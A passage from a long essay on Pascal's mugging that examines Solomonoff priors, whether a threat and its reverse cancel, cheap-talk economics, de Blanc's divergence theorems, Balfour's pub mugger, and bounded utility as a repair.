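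The law therefore has to be that a being with power over N people is at least N times less likely to threaten N deaths over five dollars and mean it than a liar is to make the same threat. The expected loss from refusing is then at most about f(N) lives. In the running example, where the powers and the plan take 500 bits, that is around 10^−150 lives, so the agent keeps its money.

This is a form of dogmatism. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* describes a "loophole" in the arguments about recklessness that lets us choose priors on which our actions are unlikely to have enormous effects. A law about petty threats is narrower than the leverage penalty, because it covers only effects that depend on somebody's demand. The physicist who studied dark energy in Yudkowsky's story could accept the equations and their implications for the future, since nobody is asking for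 five dollars. But the law doesn't help when an action might affect vast numbers of people and nobody has made a demand. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* concludes that if resources are unbounded, our own moral arithmetic puts us in the position of the mugger's victim even when there is no mugger.

The law plausibly describes how powerful beings usually behave. But like Karnofsky's bell curve, it protects the agent only if the agent is certain of it, and no observation of humans could justify that certainty. An agent that adopts the law is assuming something about minds it has never met, and that assumption is not part of the Solomonoff prior.

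### A mugger who is not a person

The evidence for the law comes from people, but the mugger claims to be something else. In one of the first exchanges under *Pascal's Mugging*, a reader asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third pointed out that if the mugger's story is true, he is not a person in the usual sense, so what we know about people may not apply to him. If it is false, he has begun with an outrageous lie for profit, and nobody should trust him.

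If human psychology is no guide to a Matrix Lord, we cannot infer from the habits of billionaires that he would not bother with five dollars. That removes an objection to paying, but it also removes a reason to believe he means what he says. Human extortionists usually have a reason to spare victims who pay, because otherwise nobody would pay them again. If we cannot guess why a being wants five dollars, we may also be unable to predict what he will do once he has it.

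In the running example, the case for paying depends heavily on human psychology. The sincere threat's 128-fold advantage over the reversed one comes entirely from an assumption, learned from people, about how speech relates to intention. Without that assumption, both kinds of being might use these words equally often, and the advantage would disappear.

One commenter replied that the mugger would still be a thinking being, so his words should have some correlation with his actions, though a weaker one than ours. By the same reasoning, he should also have some tendency to find petty threats beneath him. Doubts about how far he resembles us weaken both inferences, but the first can affect the decision even if it is weak. A slight tendency to honesty could be enough to favour paying, as long as it leaves the sincere threat even a little more probable than the reversed one. The tendency to avoid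 petty threats protects the listener only if it grows in proportion to N.

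## The threat and its reverse: should they be equally probable?

The mugger is probably lying, and if he is, only five dollars is at stake. Anything else the agent could gain or lose by paying depends on the unlikely cases in which the mugger has the power he claims. In some of those cases paying saves N people, and in others it kills them.

### What payment changes

| Hypothesis | Deaths if the agent refuses | Deaths if the agent pays |
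|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | 0 |
| Sincere threat | N | 0 |
| Reversed threat | 0 | N |
| He kills them in any case | N | N |
| He spares them in any case | 0 | 0 |

To find what paying is worth, multiply each row by its probability and subtract the expected deaths after payment from the expected deaths after refusal. Rows with the same number in both columns drop out, which leaves

value of paying = N × [P(sincere threat) − P(reversed threat)] − cost

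The probabilities are posteriors, and value is measured in lives. If a life is valued at five million dollars, the five-dollar cost equals one millionth of a life.

The lie does not appear in this formula, but it affects the size of the difference. Write S for the sincere threat, R for the reversed threat and E for the mugger's words. By Bayes' rule,

P(S | E) − P(R | E) = [P(S) × P(E | S) − P(R) × P(E | R)] / P(E)

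Liars contribute only to P(E). The more liars the agent expects, the smaller the difference becomes, but dividing by a positive number cannot make a positive difference zero or negative. The agent's suspicion, however strong, is no evidence about whether paying would save lives or cause deaths.

If the two products in the brackets were equal, their difference would be zero for every N. Paying would then be worth exactly minus five dollars, and the agent could refuse without relying on a leverage penalty, a bell curve or a law about petty threats.

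### The argument for equality

Tom McCabe, one of the first commenters under *Pascal’s Mugging*, asked why keeping the five dollars should make the deaths more likely and not less. He thought that the two possibilities cancelled. Michael Vassar agreed, and his reasons amount to an argument with two premises:

1. The two hypotheses are equally complex, so they have equal priors.
2. The mugger's words are equally probable under both.
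3. Therefore, by Bayes' rule, they have equal posteriors.

Vassar summed up the second step as "equal posteriors due to lack of entanglement between claims and facts". Entanglement here means a link between a fact and a statement that makes the statement evidence for the fact. Another reader gave the example of someone who says a woman is being attacked around the corner. The listener has no direct proof but ought to go and look, because people say such things more often when they are true. The reader saw no reason to expect a similar link between talk of magic powers and the fate of people outside the Matrix.

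A commenter named Andrew argued that an agent that takes enormous numbers seriously must also take seriously the possibility that it has the sign wrong, and that paying would make the harm more likely. He said Yudkowsky had assumed without argument that paying could only help. Andrew compared the mugger to a man with a bomb in a school. Someone considering giving that man five dollars would want to know whether the money would make him more or less likely to light the fuse, and would ask the police, who have experience of such people, whereas nobody has comparable experience of Matrix Lords.

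The argument resembles the standard reply to Pascal's wager, which appeals to the many gods there might be. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason in the same way as Pascal. In the twentieth, J. L. Mackie added that salvation might be open only to Anabaptists, Mormons or worshippers of Odin. But the number of possible gods does not by itself make them cancel out. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a game in which you win a lottery ticket by choosing 1 and nothing by choosing 0. Other games at other tables give you no reason to choose 0 at this one. You would need an equal chance that this table pays out on 0. In the wager, only a god who rewards disbelief could provide that balance, and the reader noted that unless the balance is exact, there is still a wager to be made.

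Another objection was that even if equally complex religions have equal priors, there is too much evidence about them for their posteriors to be equal. A religion with churches and scriptures has some support, however weak, that a god invented for the sake of argument lacks. Similarly, someone has asserted the mugger's threat, but no one has asserted its reverse. Vassar was replying to this objection when he made his remark about entanglement. He accepted that someone had made the claim, but denied that it favoured either hypothesis.

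In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses a more ordinary kind of cancellation. Almost any act has vast effects that nobody can foresee. A driver who stops for a pedestrian delays the cars behind, which may change when some couple conceives a child, and so which child is born and what that child's descendants do. One of them may be a tyrant. This gives the driver no reason to keep going, because driving on could lead to a tyrant in just as many equally plausible ways. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks that when the evidence is symmetric in this way, we are justified in giving the two possibilities equal probability. In complex cluelessness, by contrast, an agent has specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that saves lives also changes the size of the future population, for better or worse.

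Before the mugger speaks, the agent seems to be in a state of simple cluelessness. Afterwards, the mugger's claim gives the agent a specific reason to expect deaths if it refuses, though it may also have some reasons to expect the opposite. The argument that the threat and its reverse are equally probable works only if the mugger's words don't make one more likely than the other.

### Are the two threats equally complex?

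One commenter defended the first premise with the example of an artificial agent that is about to save a drowning child. Suppose the program that runs the universe contains this clause: if the agent saves the child, erase 3^^^^3 people; otherwise, carry on as normal. If the two branches are swapped, the people die only if the agent lets the child drown. The two clauses contain the same instructions in a different order. The commenter argued that any detail added to one clause could be matched by an equally long detail in the other.

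This works in a programming language that always lists both branches, but other languages allow a shorter form with one condition and one action. In one such language, the reversed threat might be "if he gets the money, kill" and the sincere threat "if he does not get the money, kill", which is longer because of the "not". In a language built around "unless", the sincere threat would be "unless he gets the money, kill", and it would be the shorter of the two. Since each extra bit halves the prior, the choice of reference machine can determine which threat starts out more probable.

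The gap between the two probabilities cannot be very large on an ordinary machine. The shortest program for the sincere threat becomes a program for the reversed threat if we insert an instruction that reverses the mugger's rule just before he acts on it. The new program prints exactly the same observations, including the mugger's words. In a program of 505 bits, marking the place for the insertion takes about nine bits, and the instruction itself might take three more. The shortest program for the reversed threat is therefore at most about 12 bits longer than the shortest one for the sincere threat. The same insertion also turns a reversed threat into a sincere one, so the shortest program for the reversed threat can be at most about 12 bits shorter. If only the shortest programs counted, neither threat could be more than about 4,000 times as probable as the other, however large N was.

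That limit makes the two threats nearly equal by the standards of this subject, but the first premise requires exact equality. A tie between the shortest programs would not be enough, because longer programs also contribute to the prior. Suppose that each threat has a shortest program of 505 bits, and that the two threats' programs match in length one for one, except for one extra program of 1,505 bits for the sincere threat. Relative to the lie, whose program is 20 bits long, the extra program adds 2^−1,485, or about 1 in 10^447, to the probability of the sincere threat. Paying then breaks even at N = 10^441, which has only 442 digits.

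Someone could design a symmetrical reference machine, on which the first bit of input decided whether a rule of this kind applied to payment or to refusal. Every such program would then have a counterpart of the same length with the opposite rule. But the designer could just as easily make one of the two rules require an extra bit. Program length gives no reason to prefer the symmetrical machine, so anyone who chose it for its symmetry would be assuming the first premise.

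The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of reference machine. On a natural machine, an agent that has seen ten zeros expects another zero. On a "gruesome" machine, the shorter program may be the one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the agent expects a one. Defenders of the prior usually point out that the two agents' predictions almost surely converge as they see more of the same data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that no agent that could exist can rely on this defence, because neither prior is computable. A real agent must use a computable approximation, such as the one it gets by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

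The guarantee of convergence does not extend to such approximations. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. Neth applies a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which says that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. An advocate of Solomonoff prediction must therefore choose between a prior that guarantees convergence but that nobody can use and a usable prior without the guarantee.

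The theorems concern sequences of observations, so applying them to the mugging is an inference. Ideal agents with different reference machines need never agree about the two threats, since the deaths leave no trace in what they observe. Agents that use approximations may also disagree forever about threats they can check, and their estimates may change without any new evidence. Suppose an agent searches for an hour and finds a program of 505 bits for the sincere threat and one of 506 bits for the reversed threat. After another hour, it finds one of 504 bits for the reversed threat. The agent now estimates that the reversed threat is more probable, and it cannot know whether a third hour would change the order back.

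### Do the words favour the sincere threat?

The second premise concerns testimony. Nick Tarleton, another early commenter, thought it very implausible that the mugger's statement provided no evidence at all, though he conceded that the evidence might be weak enough to make the problem much less serious. Yudkowsky replied that no evidence could possibly be that weak.

The argument for thinking the threat more probable than its reverse is that people tend to keep their word. A commenter who was sceptical of remote threats described two robbers who each demand ten dollars. One has a home-made pistol, and the other is unarmed but says that a friend with a sniper's rifle is watching from a few hundred yards away. The commenter wanted to show that a sensible person does not let the more spectacular threat dominate every decision. Someone replied that not paying the unarmed robber still makes a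 shot from the sniper more likely, if only slightly, and that the same holds for Pascal's mugger. Similarly, the reader who imagined a mugger with a long record of carrying out small threats thought that the threat and its reverse cancel out only because of the details of Yudkowsky's example, and that a few past dealings with the mugger would upset the balance.

Past dealings would matter. A man who has always done what he threatened is more likely to carry out his threat than to do the reverse, if he has the power at all. A stranger has no such record, and one from outside the Matrix may not even want what he asks for. One commenter supposed that he threatens people just to test them. Another thought a Pascal's mugging would most plausibly be a test of whether our simulation calculated expected utility coherently, run by someone who would switch it off if it failed. A tester might punish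 an agent for giving in.

One reader pointed out that a mugger has no obvious reason to torture people only if he does get the money. Another replied that if he ever became a god, he would be tempted to offer people versions of Pascal's wager with the consequences reversed. He would threaten to torture people unless he got five dollars, and then torture them only if he got it. He could not see why everyone assumed that meeting a trickster was less likely than meeting a sincere mugger. His comment is at least evidence that a human mind can find the reversed threat attractive.

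Another commenter noted that when a person known for sarcasm says "I will do X", the statement makes X less likely. The listener has to know what kind of person is speaking to tell whether a statement makes X more or less likely, and we know almost nothing about the mugger. A different reader concluded that for every possible mind that acts in one way, there is another that does the opposite, so the listener should give each a probability of one half.

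Pairing every mind with its opposite does not make the two groups equally probable. Someone replied that some minds are more likely than others, often only slightly, and that slight differences matter when multiplied by 3^^^3. A Solomonoff reasoner weights each mind according to its program and has to add up the weights on each side. Ignorance about the mugger's character is a good reason to think the totals are close, but showing that they are equal would require an argument for why beings with opposite plans would choose the same words.

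### A speaker who wants the money either way

Economists have studied a similar question as "cheap talk", statements that a speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check before acting. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who acts on what he hears. In their best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to the number, while the speaker wants him to choose a slightly higher one.

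Suppose the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener's action to be 0.1 higher than that number. He cannot credibly report the exact number, because he would exaggerate and the listener would allow for it. He can credibly say only whether it is below or above 0.3. The listener responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 would like the action to be 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers to say "low" if his number is lower than 0.3 and "high" if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. The more the two people's interests differ, the less information the speaker can convey, and once he wants the action to be higher by 0.25 or more, he cannot convey any.

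The mugger wants five dollars whatever he plans to do with his victims. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid, 2020) studies speakers like him, whose preferences about the listener's action do not depend on the facts. Such a speaker must expect the same benefit from every message he uses, because otherwise he would send the most effective one whatever the facts. He can still convey information in some situations. For example, a shop assistant who earns the same commission on two cameras has no reason to mislead a customer about which is better. But the mugger's listener can only pay or refuse, and the mugger always prefers payment.

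Suppose that the usual threat gets money from three listeners in ten, and that anything else he could say gets it from one in ten. A being who will kill unless he gets the money uses the usual threat. A being who will kill if he gets the money uses it too, because "I will kill them if you pay me" is a poor way to ask for five dollars. The words are then equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent learns nothing about which threat it faces. (If two different sentences worked equally well, sincere beings might happen to prefer one of them and reversed beings the other, but neither kind would have a reason to.)

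This is the strongest argument for the second premise, since it also explains why human threats do carry information. A kidnapper who wants future ransoms has a reason to do what he says, because later families will hear whether the hostage came home. Someone who makes a threat that nobody can ever check has no such reputation to protect, so the honesty of human extortionists is a poor guide to his.

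The argument assumes that beings of both kinds want the money equally and choose their words only for their effect. Some beings might simply dislike lying. Let a share h of the beings with the power always announce their real plan, and let a share t, the tricksters, always announce the opposite. All the others make the usual threat whenever it suits them, with a probability q that is the same for both plans. Honest beings with a sincere threat and tricksters with a reversed one also use these words with probability q. An honest being with a reversed threat does not use them, and neither does a trickster with a sincere one. Then

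P(words | sincere threat) / P(words | reversed threat) = q(1 − t) / q(1 − h) = (1 − t) / (1 − h)

If there are no tricksters and one being in a million is honest, the sincere threat is more probable than the reversed one by one part in a million. The two are equally probable only if the shares of honest beings and tricksters are exactly equal, and the theory of cheap talk doesn't imply that they are.

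### From 128 to 1 down to a tie

In the running example, the powers and the plan took 500 bits under both hypotheses, so the example assumed the first premise. The words took 5 bits under the sincere threat and 12 under the reversed one. That 7-bit gap implies that more than 99% of beings who planned to kill if they got the money would be too honest to disguise the plan. The argument from cheap talk suggests a much smaller gap, or none. The table keeps the sincere threat at 505 bits and varies the number of bits for the words under the reversed threat.

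| Bits for the words under the reversed threat | Total bits | Odds of sincere to reversed | P(sincere) − P(reversed) | Paying breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 512 | 128 to 1 | 9.9 × 10^−147 | N ≈ 10^140 |
| 6 | 506 | 2 to 1 | 5 × 10^−147 | N ≈ 2 × 10^140 |
| 5 | 505 | 1 to 1 | 0 | no N |
| 4 | 504 | 1 to 2 | −10^−146 | no N |

With 12 bits, the reversed threat reduces the expected benefit of paying by less than 1%, so the earlier calculations could safely ignore it. With 6 bits, it halves the benefit, which the mugger can offset by doubling N. With 5 bits, paying has no expected benefit, however large N is.

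Only an exact tie has this effect. If the sincere threat is more probable by one part in a million, the difference is about 10^−152, and paying breaks even at N = 10^146. Each time the difference shrinks by a factor of ten, the mugger has to add one digit to N. To make paying not worthwhile at N = 3^^^^3, the two probabilities would have to agree to more decimal places than anybody could write down. Yudkowsky made this point by supposing a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, which multiplied by 3^^^^3 is still practically 3^^^^3.

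If the reversed threat is the more probable one, as in the last row, the agent refuses to pay, which seems to be the right answer. But when Andrew suggested that the sign might be negative, Yudkowsky replied in *Pascal's Mugging*, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." At N = 10^150, the agent expects paying to cause about ten thousand deaths. It would give up its savings to stop a passer-by from handing the mugger five dollars, and at larger N it would sacrifice a city. The mugger could also still exploit it. If the agent thinks that powerful beings tend to do the opposite of what they say, the mugger can get the money by saying that he will kill N people if he is paid.

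Another person can make the reversed threat explicitly. One commenter said he was "anti-mugging" everybody, and that if any reader gave in to a Pascal's mugging, he would do something much worse than whatever the mugger had threatened. A critic answered that this was less credible than a threat made in person, partly because the commenter would have to find out who had given in. To compensate, he would need a far larger number than "much" suggests. When both threats have been made, an agent with unbounded utilities sides with whoever named the larger number, unless the smaller threat is more credible by a comparable factor.

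### Evidence from people who say nothing

One commenter argued that anyone who takes the trickster seriously ends up in absurdity. The argument rests on the conservation of expected evidence, a consequence of the rules of probability. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, so if hearing E would raise the probability of H, not hearing it must lower that probability. Suppose the threat "I will kill unless you pay" is evidence that the speaker will kill if you do pay. Then, according to the commenter, everyone who doesn't make the threat gives you evidence that they will kill unless you pay, which is absurd.

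The first half of the inference is correct. If the threat raises the probability of a reversed threat, silence lowers it. But silence need not raise the probability of the sincere threat, because a silent stranger most likely has no powers. Hearing the mugger can make both threats more probable, and silence then makes both less probable. The argument also does not work against someone who thinks the mugger's words favour neither threat, since silence then favours neither.

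It does have some force against a person who thinks that the words favour the reversed threat over the sincere one. Suppose that beings with the two plans are equally common, that those with a reversed plan make the usual threat two times in a million, and that those with a sincere plan make it once in a million. After hearing the threat, the agent considers the reversed plan twice as probable. After silence, the odds of sincere to reversed are

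(1 − 0.000001) / (1 − 0.000002) ≈ 1.000001

So silence favours the sincere plan by one part in a million. A shift that small is harmless in ordinary life, but when the agent multiplies it by N, it leads to the absurd conclusion that the agent should pay strangers who have asked for nothing. Another reader had already suggested that Yudkowsky's artificial agent might send everybody five dollars with a note saying "Here is a tribute; please don't kill a huge number of people".

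Someone who trusts the mugger has the same problem. If the threat is evidence for the sincere plan, silence is slight evidence for the reversed one, and the agent should avoid giving money to people who have not threatened it. Conservation of expected evidence therefore shows that if the mugger's words are evidence, everyone else's silence is too. It does not show that tricksters are less common than honest beings.

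### Typing QWERTYUIOP

McCabe's own example involves no speaker. He pointed out that the overlords of our simulation might have programmed it so that typing QWERTYUIOP causes an almost infinite amount of death and suffering outside it. He typed the letters anyway, because nothing linked them to that result more than to the opposite one. Another commenter thought people could mug themselves this way by imagining that any choice decides whether 3^^^^3 people are created and destroyed.

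A reader tried to distinguish McCabe's example from the mugging by arguing that we have no evidence about whether the keystrokes kill or save. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and the priors for killing and saving are, as far as we know, the same. The mugger's threat, however, adds slight evidence on one side. The argument for equality therefore needs only its first premise in McCabe's example but both premises in the mugging.

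Yudkowsky questioned the first premise even here. He argued that typing the letters killing people and typing them saving people are different scenarios, so an agent that calculated their priors without trying to make them match might get different values. Someone defending McCabe asked how a computation could produce a difference without any data. For a Solomonoff reasoner, the difference comes from the lengths of the programs, and an extra "not" in one of them is enough to make the priors differ.

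The keystrokes may also come with evidence. A reader suggested that the operator of the simulation might have put the thought of QWERTYUIOP into your mind. If so, having the thought is itself a message, but it doesn't indicate whether you should type or refrain. An agent that considered every such possibility would find one attached to everything it did. One commenter imagined never being able to wipe his nose because he had calculated that doing so was very slightly more likely to kill 3^^^^3 people in a parallel universe than to save them.

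Nobody hesitates over the keyboard, and Greaves's account of simple cluelessness explains why a person needn't. The explanation relies on judging the two stories equally plausible. A person can do that without comparing program lengths, and would not change their mind on learning that one programming language contains the word "unless". A Solomonoff reasoner has to compare program lengths, so the keyboard is as dangerous to it as the mugger, even when nobody has made a threat.

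### How far the symmetry goes

A reasoner may treat the mugger's statement as very weak evidence about what payment would do. The mugger wants the money whatever he intends, nobody will ever check what he did, and the human record of keeping promises and threats comes from dealings in which people do check. The odds of 128 to 1 in the running example were much too generous to him. Odds close to even are more reasonable, and it is uncertain which way they lean.

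This does not show that the two threats are exactly equally probable under the Solomonoff prior. The prior depends on a machine that nobody has specified and sums over programs that nobody can list, so an exact tie would be a coincidence unless someone built it into the prior. A person may still decide to treat the two threats as equally probable because the available evidence does not distinguish them. That is a reasonable principle for judging evidence, but it does not follow from Solomonoff induction and has to be added to it.

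A person who treats the threat and its reverse as equally probable has no reason to pay the mugger, so the loss of five dollars decides against paying. An agent committed to a precise prior cannot simply assume that the two probabilities are equal. Its prior fixes the difference between them, which is almost certainly not zero. With N = 3^^^^3, the agent will either pay or go to extremes to avoid paying, depending on the sign of that difference, which it cannot reliably compute.

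## From posterior to decision: unbounded stakes and the proposed repairs

The mugger only points out possibilities that a Solomonoff reasoner should already have been considering. In some programs 3^^^^3 lives depend on a stranger getting five dollars, and in others they depend on what the agent has for lunch. If the agent's utility grows without limit with the number of lives saved, the sum of its expected utility over all such programs does not converge.

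### Expected utility without a mugger

De Blanc, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proved this for a very simple agent. It puts a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. It has tried a few inputs and is now considering a new one, k. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far.
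- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and a computable function gives a positive lower limit for that probability from the hypothesis's program. The Solomonoff prior satisfies this, because a program of n bits gives its hypothesis a weight of at least 2^−n.
- The agent's utility depends on the number it gets back, and the size of that utility is never less than some computable function that grows without limit.

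The expected utility of k is the sum of p(f) × U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f. The proof that this sum never settles has five steps:

1. Number all the programs, and let B(x) be the largest number that any program from 0 to x returns for the input k, leaving aside those that never finish. The values of B resemble the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 to measure how much a machine of a given size can print before it stops.
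2. No computable function keeps up with B. Suppose that one did from some point on. By adding a constant to it, we would get a computable function F that was larger than B everywhere. A theorem by Stephen Kleene allows a program to make use of its own number, so there is a program, number m, that returns F(m) for every input. But program m is one of the programs from 0 to m, so B(m) is at least F(m), which is a contradiction.
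3. From any program n that returns a number for k, build a hypothesis about the environment. It agrees with all the results so far, and for a new input it returns the first number whose utility is sure to be at least as large in size as the number program n returns. Do this for the record-holders, the programs that return B(1), B(2) and so on. The hypothesis built from the record-holder for B(j) has a utility of at least B(j) in size.
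4. The recipe in step 3 is computable, and so is the lower limit on the probabilities. There is therefore a computable function q such that the hypothesis for B(j) has a probability of at least 1/q(j).
5. By step 2, B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many values of j. Each time, probability times utility is more than 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many terms of this size cannot converge.

If utility is bounded, the expected-utility sum always converges. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

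The proof works however slowly utility grows, as long as it has no upper limit. Suppose an agent values N lives at the number of digits in N, so that a billion lives are worth only ten times as much as one. That function is computable and unbounded, so its expected utilities diverge despite the diminishing returns. A leverage penalty avoids the theorem by breaking the second condition. A lower limit on the probability would require knowing how many lives the program puts at stake, and no general method can work that out from the program's text.

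This agent is in a worse position than one that pays every mugger. It cannot conclude that paying is better than refusing, or that eating is better than starving, because none of these options has an expected utility.

In his 2009 paper, de Blanc extended the result to an agent that keeps acting and perceiving, and whose utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If that utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, the expected utility is undefined. Further observation doesn't help, because the environments in the proof fit everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probabilities.

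Each of these environments also plays a fixed sequence of perceptions whatever the agent does. Striking them out for that reason, as we can strike out the worlds in which the mugger kills his victims whether or not he gets the money, would still leave infinitely many large terms on both sides of the comparison between paying and refusing. This is because a small addition to each program makes it play its wonderful sequence only if the agent pays, and a similar addition makes it do so only if the agent refuses.

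De Blanc thinks the simplest way out is a bounded utility function. He also suggests that the agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can calculate. For example, if the value of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded, yet every policy has a finite expected utility. Utility could also depend on something other than perceptions, in which case his theorem would not apply.

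The mugger's victims fall under this last exception because their deaths change nothing that the agent perceives, so neither theorem covers them. De Blanc suspected that his argument might extend to other kinds of utility. A similar argument does work for an agent that treats program weights as beliefs about unseen people. Let N_k again be the number written as a 3, then k arrows, then another 3. For every k, worlds in which a being sincerely threatens to kill N_k people contribute at least a fixed multiple of N_k/k² expected deaths, which is more than one death for all but the first few k. If the agent values lives in proportion to their number, its expected utility therefore also diverges.

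### A pint of beer and ten quadrillion people

Nobody would take most of the hypotheses in de Blanc's proof seriously. Balfour uses more ordinary ones in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. In his example, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint and hands over some academic papers, which the descendant checks online. The papers suggest that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years and that ten quadrillion (10^16) people could live on it in that time.

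The stranger then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a billion. The stranger adds that the brewery behind Pascal's ale also develops vaccines and is £2 short on an electricity bill. If Pascal bought one more pint, the factory would stay open and finish the vaccine in time. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a million if the plague is real. The chance that the pint saves humanity is therefore 10^−9 × 10^−6 = 10^−15, and the expected gain is 10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

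Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early from some other cause, which reduces the gain to a tenth of a life. The mugger puts this at two hundred days, assuming a life of about 20,000 days, though a tenth of that is 2,000. At five million dollars a life, a tenth of a life is worth $500,000, and Pascal buys the pint. He would have had to buy it even if he cared nothing for future generations. About eight billion people are alive today, and a 10^−15 chance of saving them is worth eight millionths of a life, or $40.

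Suspicion has more effect here than against a man who threatens 3^^^^3 people. The stranger has left his wallet at home and wants a drink, and his word is the only evidence for the story about the brewery. If £2 is about $2.50, Pascal can keep his money once he decides that the story is more than 200,000 times less likely than he first thought. The mugger cannot offset this suspicion by naming a larger number, because the habitability of the Earth fixes the number.

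But Balfour's mugger has a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to trust him. He argues that every action carries some tiny risk of destroying humanity. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes a diplomatic building and might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally absurd story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make some future leader slightly more impulsive than the first shop's soothing blue would. Since he can tell such stories about everything, Pascal proposes to treat the risks as equal.

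The mugger answers that having a story for each shop does not make the risks equal. If Pascal expects 10^14 future lives, a difference of one in 10^20 between the two risks of extinction is worth a millionth of a life, or five dollars, which could easily exceed the difference in grocery prices. Pascal would have to think about extinction before every step he took, and the mugger warns him that he might even have to commit murder. Nobody is trying to deceive him about the shops, so he can't discount these risks by citing a motive to lie. The stakes are finite and his expected utilities exist, but he has no way to estimate the differences that determine what he should do.

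### The devil's tickets

Perhaps the mistake is to let enormous stakes make up for tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid this. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on:

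| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces your chance of winning by only a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, you have exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

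Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any sure prize and any positive probability, however small, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure one.
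- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

They mostly leave the third possibility to other writers. An agent that accepted it could approve of every trade and still deny that the last ticket was better than the first, but it would need another rule for when to stop trading.

An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. For any sure prize x and any probability p above zero, there is then a prize worth more than 1/p times as much as x, and the agent prefers a chance p of that prize to x. Bostrom's mugger offers the same kind of gamble as the devil's last ticket, but without the 50,000 steps that lead up to it.

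Ordinary caution about risk doesn't change this. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent replaces each probability p with a smaller weight r(p). A prize with utility u then contributes r(p) × u, which still grows without limit if u does.

### A limit on what can be at stake

Suppose the agent counts the deaths of N people as

N / (1 + N/L)

ordinary deaths. This is almost exactly N when N is small, and it never reaches L. With L = 10^20 and the running example's odds of 10^−146, refusing the mugger loses at most 10^−126 lives in expectation, so the agent keeps its five dollars. It can still learn. If the mugger tore open the sky and convinced the agent that he was probably telling the truth, it would pay at once. Unlike a leverage penalty, the limit changes what the agent cares about and leaves its beliefs alone.

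A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online post about the mugging, asked whether an agent whose utility has almost levelled off might choose to cure 1,000,000 people of terminal cancer and receive a dollar rather than cure 1,000,001. Another commenter replied that it need not, because the agent can first add everything up on the unbounded scale and then convert the total to a finite scale. This preserves the order of all certain outcomes and changes only how the agent gambles.

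The first reader also noted that a limit on utility only limits what a mugger can offer, so for any given probability the agent would still pay something, and the amount depends on the limit, L. A limit of 10^20 lives does not stop Balfour's stranger, who needs to offer only 10^16. At a probability of 10^−15, Pascal can keep his £2 only if L is below about 500 million. With a limit that low, he would have to regard the deaths of all eight billion people alive today as less bad than 500 million separate deaths. A limit high enough for ordinary morality therefore stops Yudkowsky's mugger but not Balfour's.

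Beckstead and Thomas describe further costs. Suppose that 10^10 happy years bring you very close to the limit. You are then offered a coin toss, with a choice of two bets:

- Heads gives you 10^10 happy years, and tails gives you an hour of misery.
- Heads gives you 10^80 happy years, and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery.

The 10^70-fold increase in happy life hardly adds to your utility, so you should take the first bet to avoid one second of misery. The probabilities here are one half, so you can't defend this conclusion by saying that people reason badly about tiny chances.

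The limit also makes distant events matter. If a great many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to its upper limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then be a trivial improvement. The limit can also still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians believe the past was good too but cannot rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records. The Utopians can either help everybody a little if the records are right, or help a few people if the records are false. If the records are right, the world is already so good that further benefits barely count, so the Utopians should choose the help that works only if the records are false.

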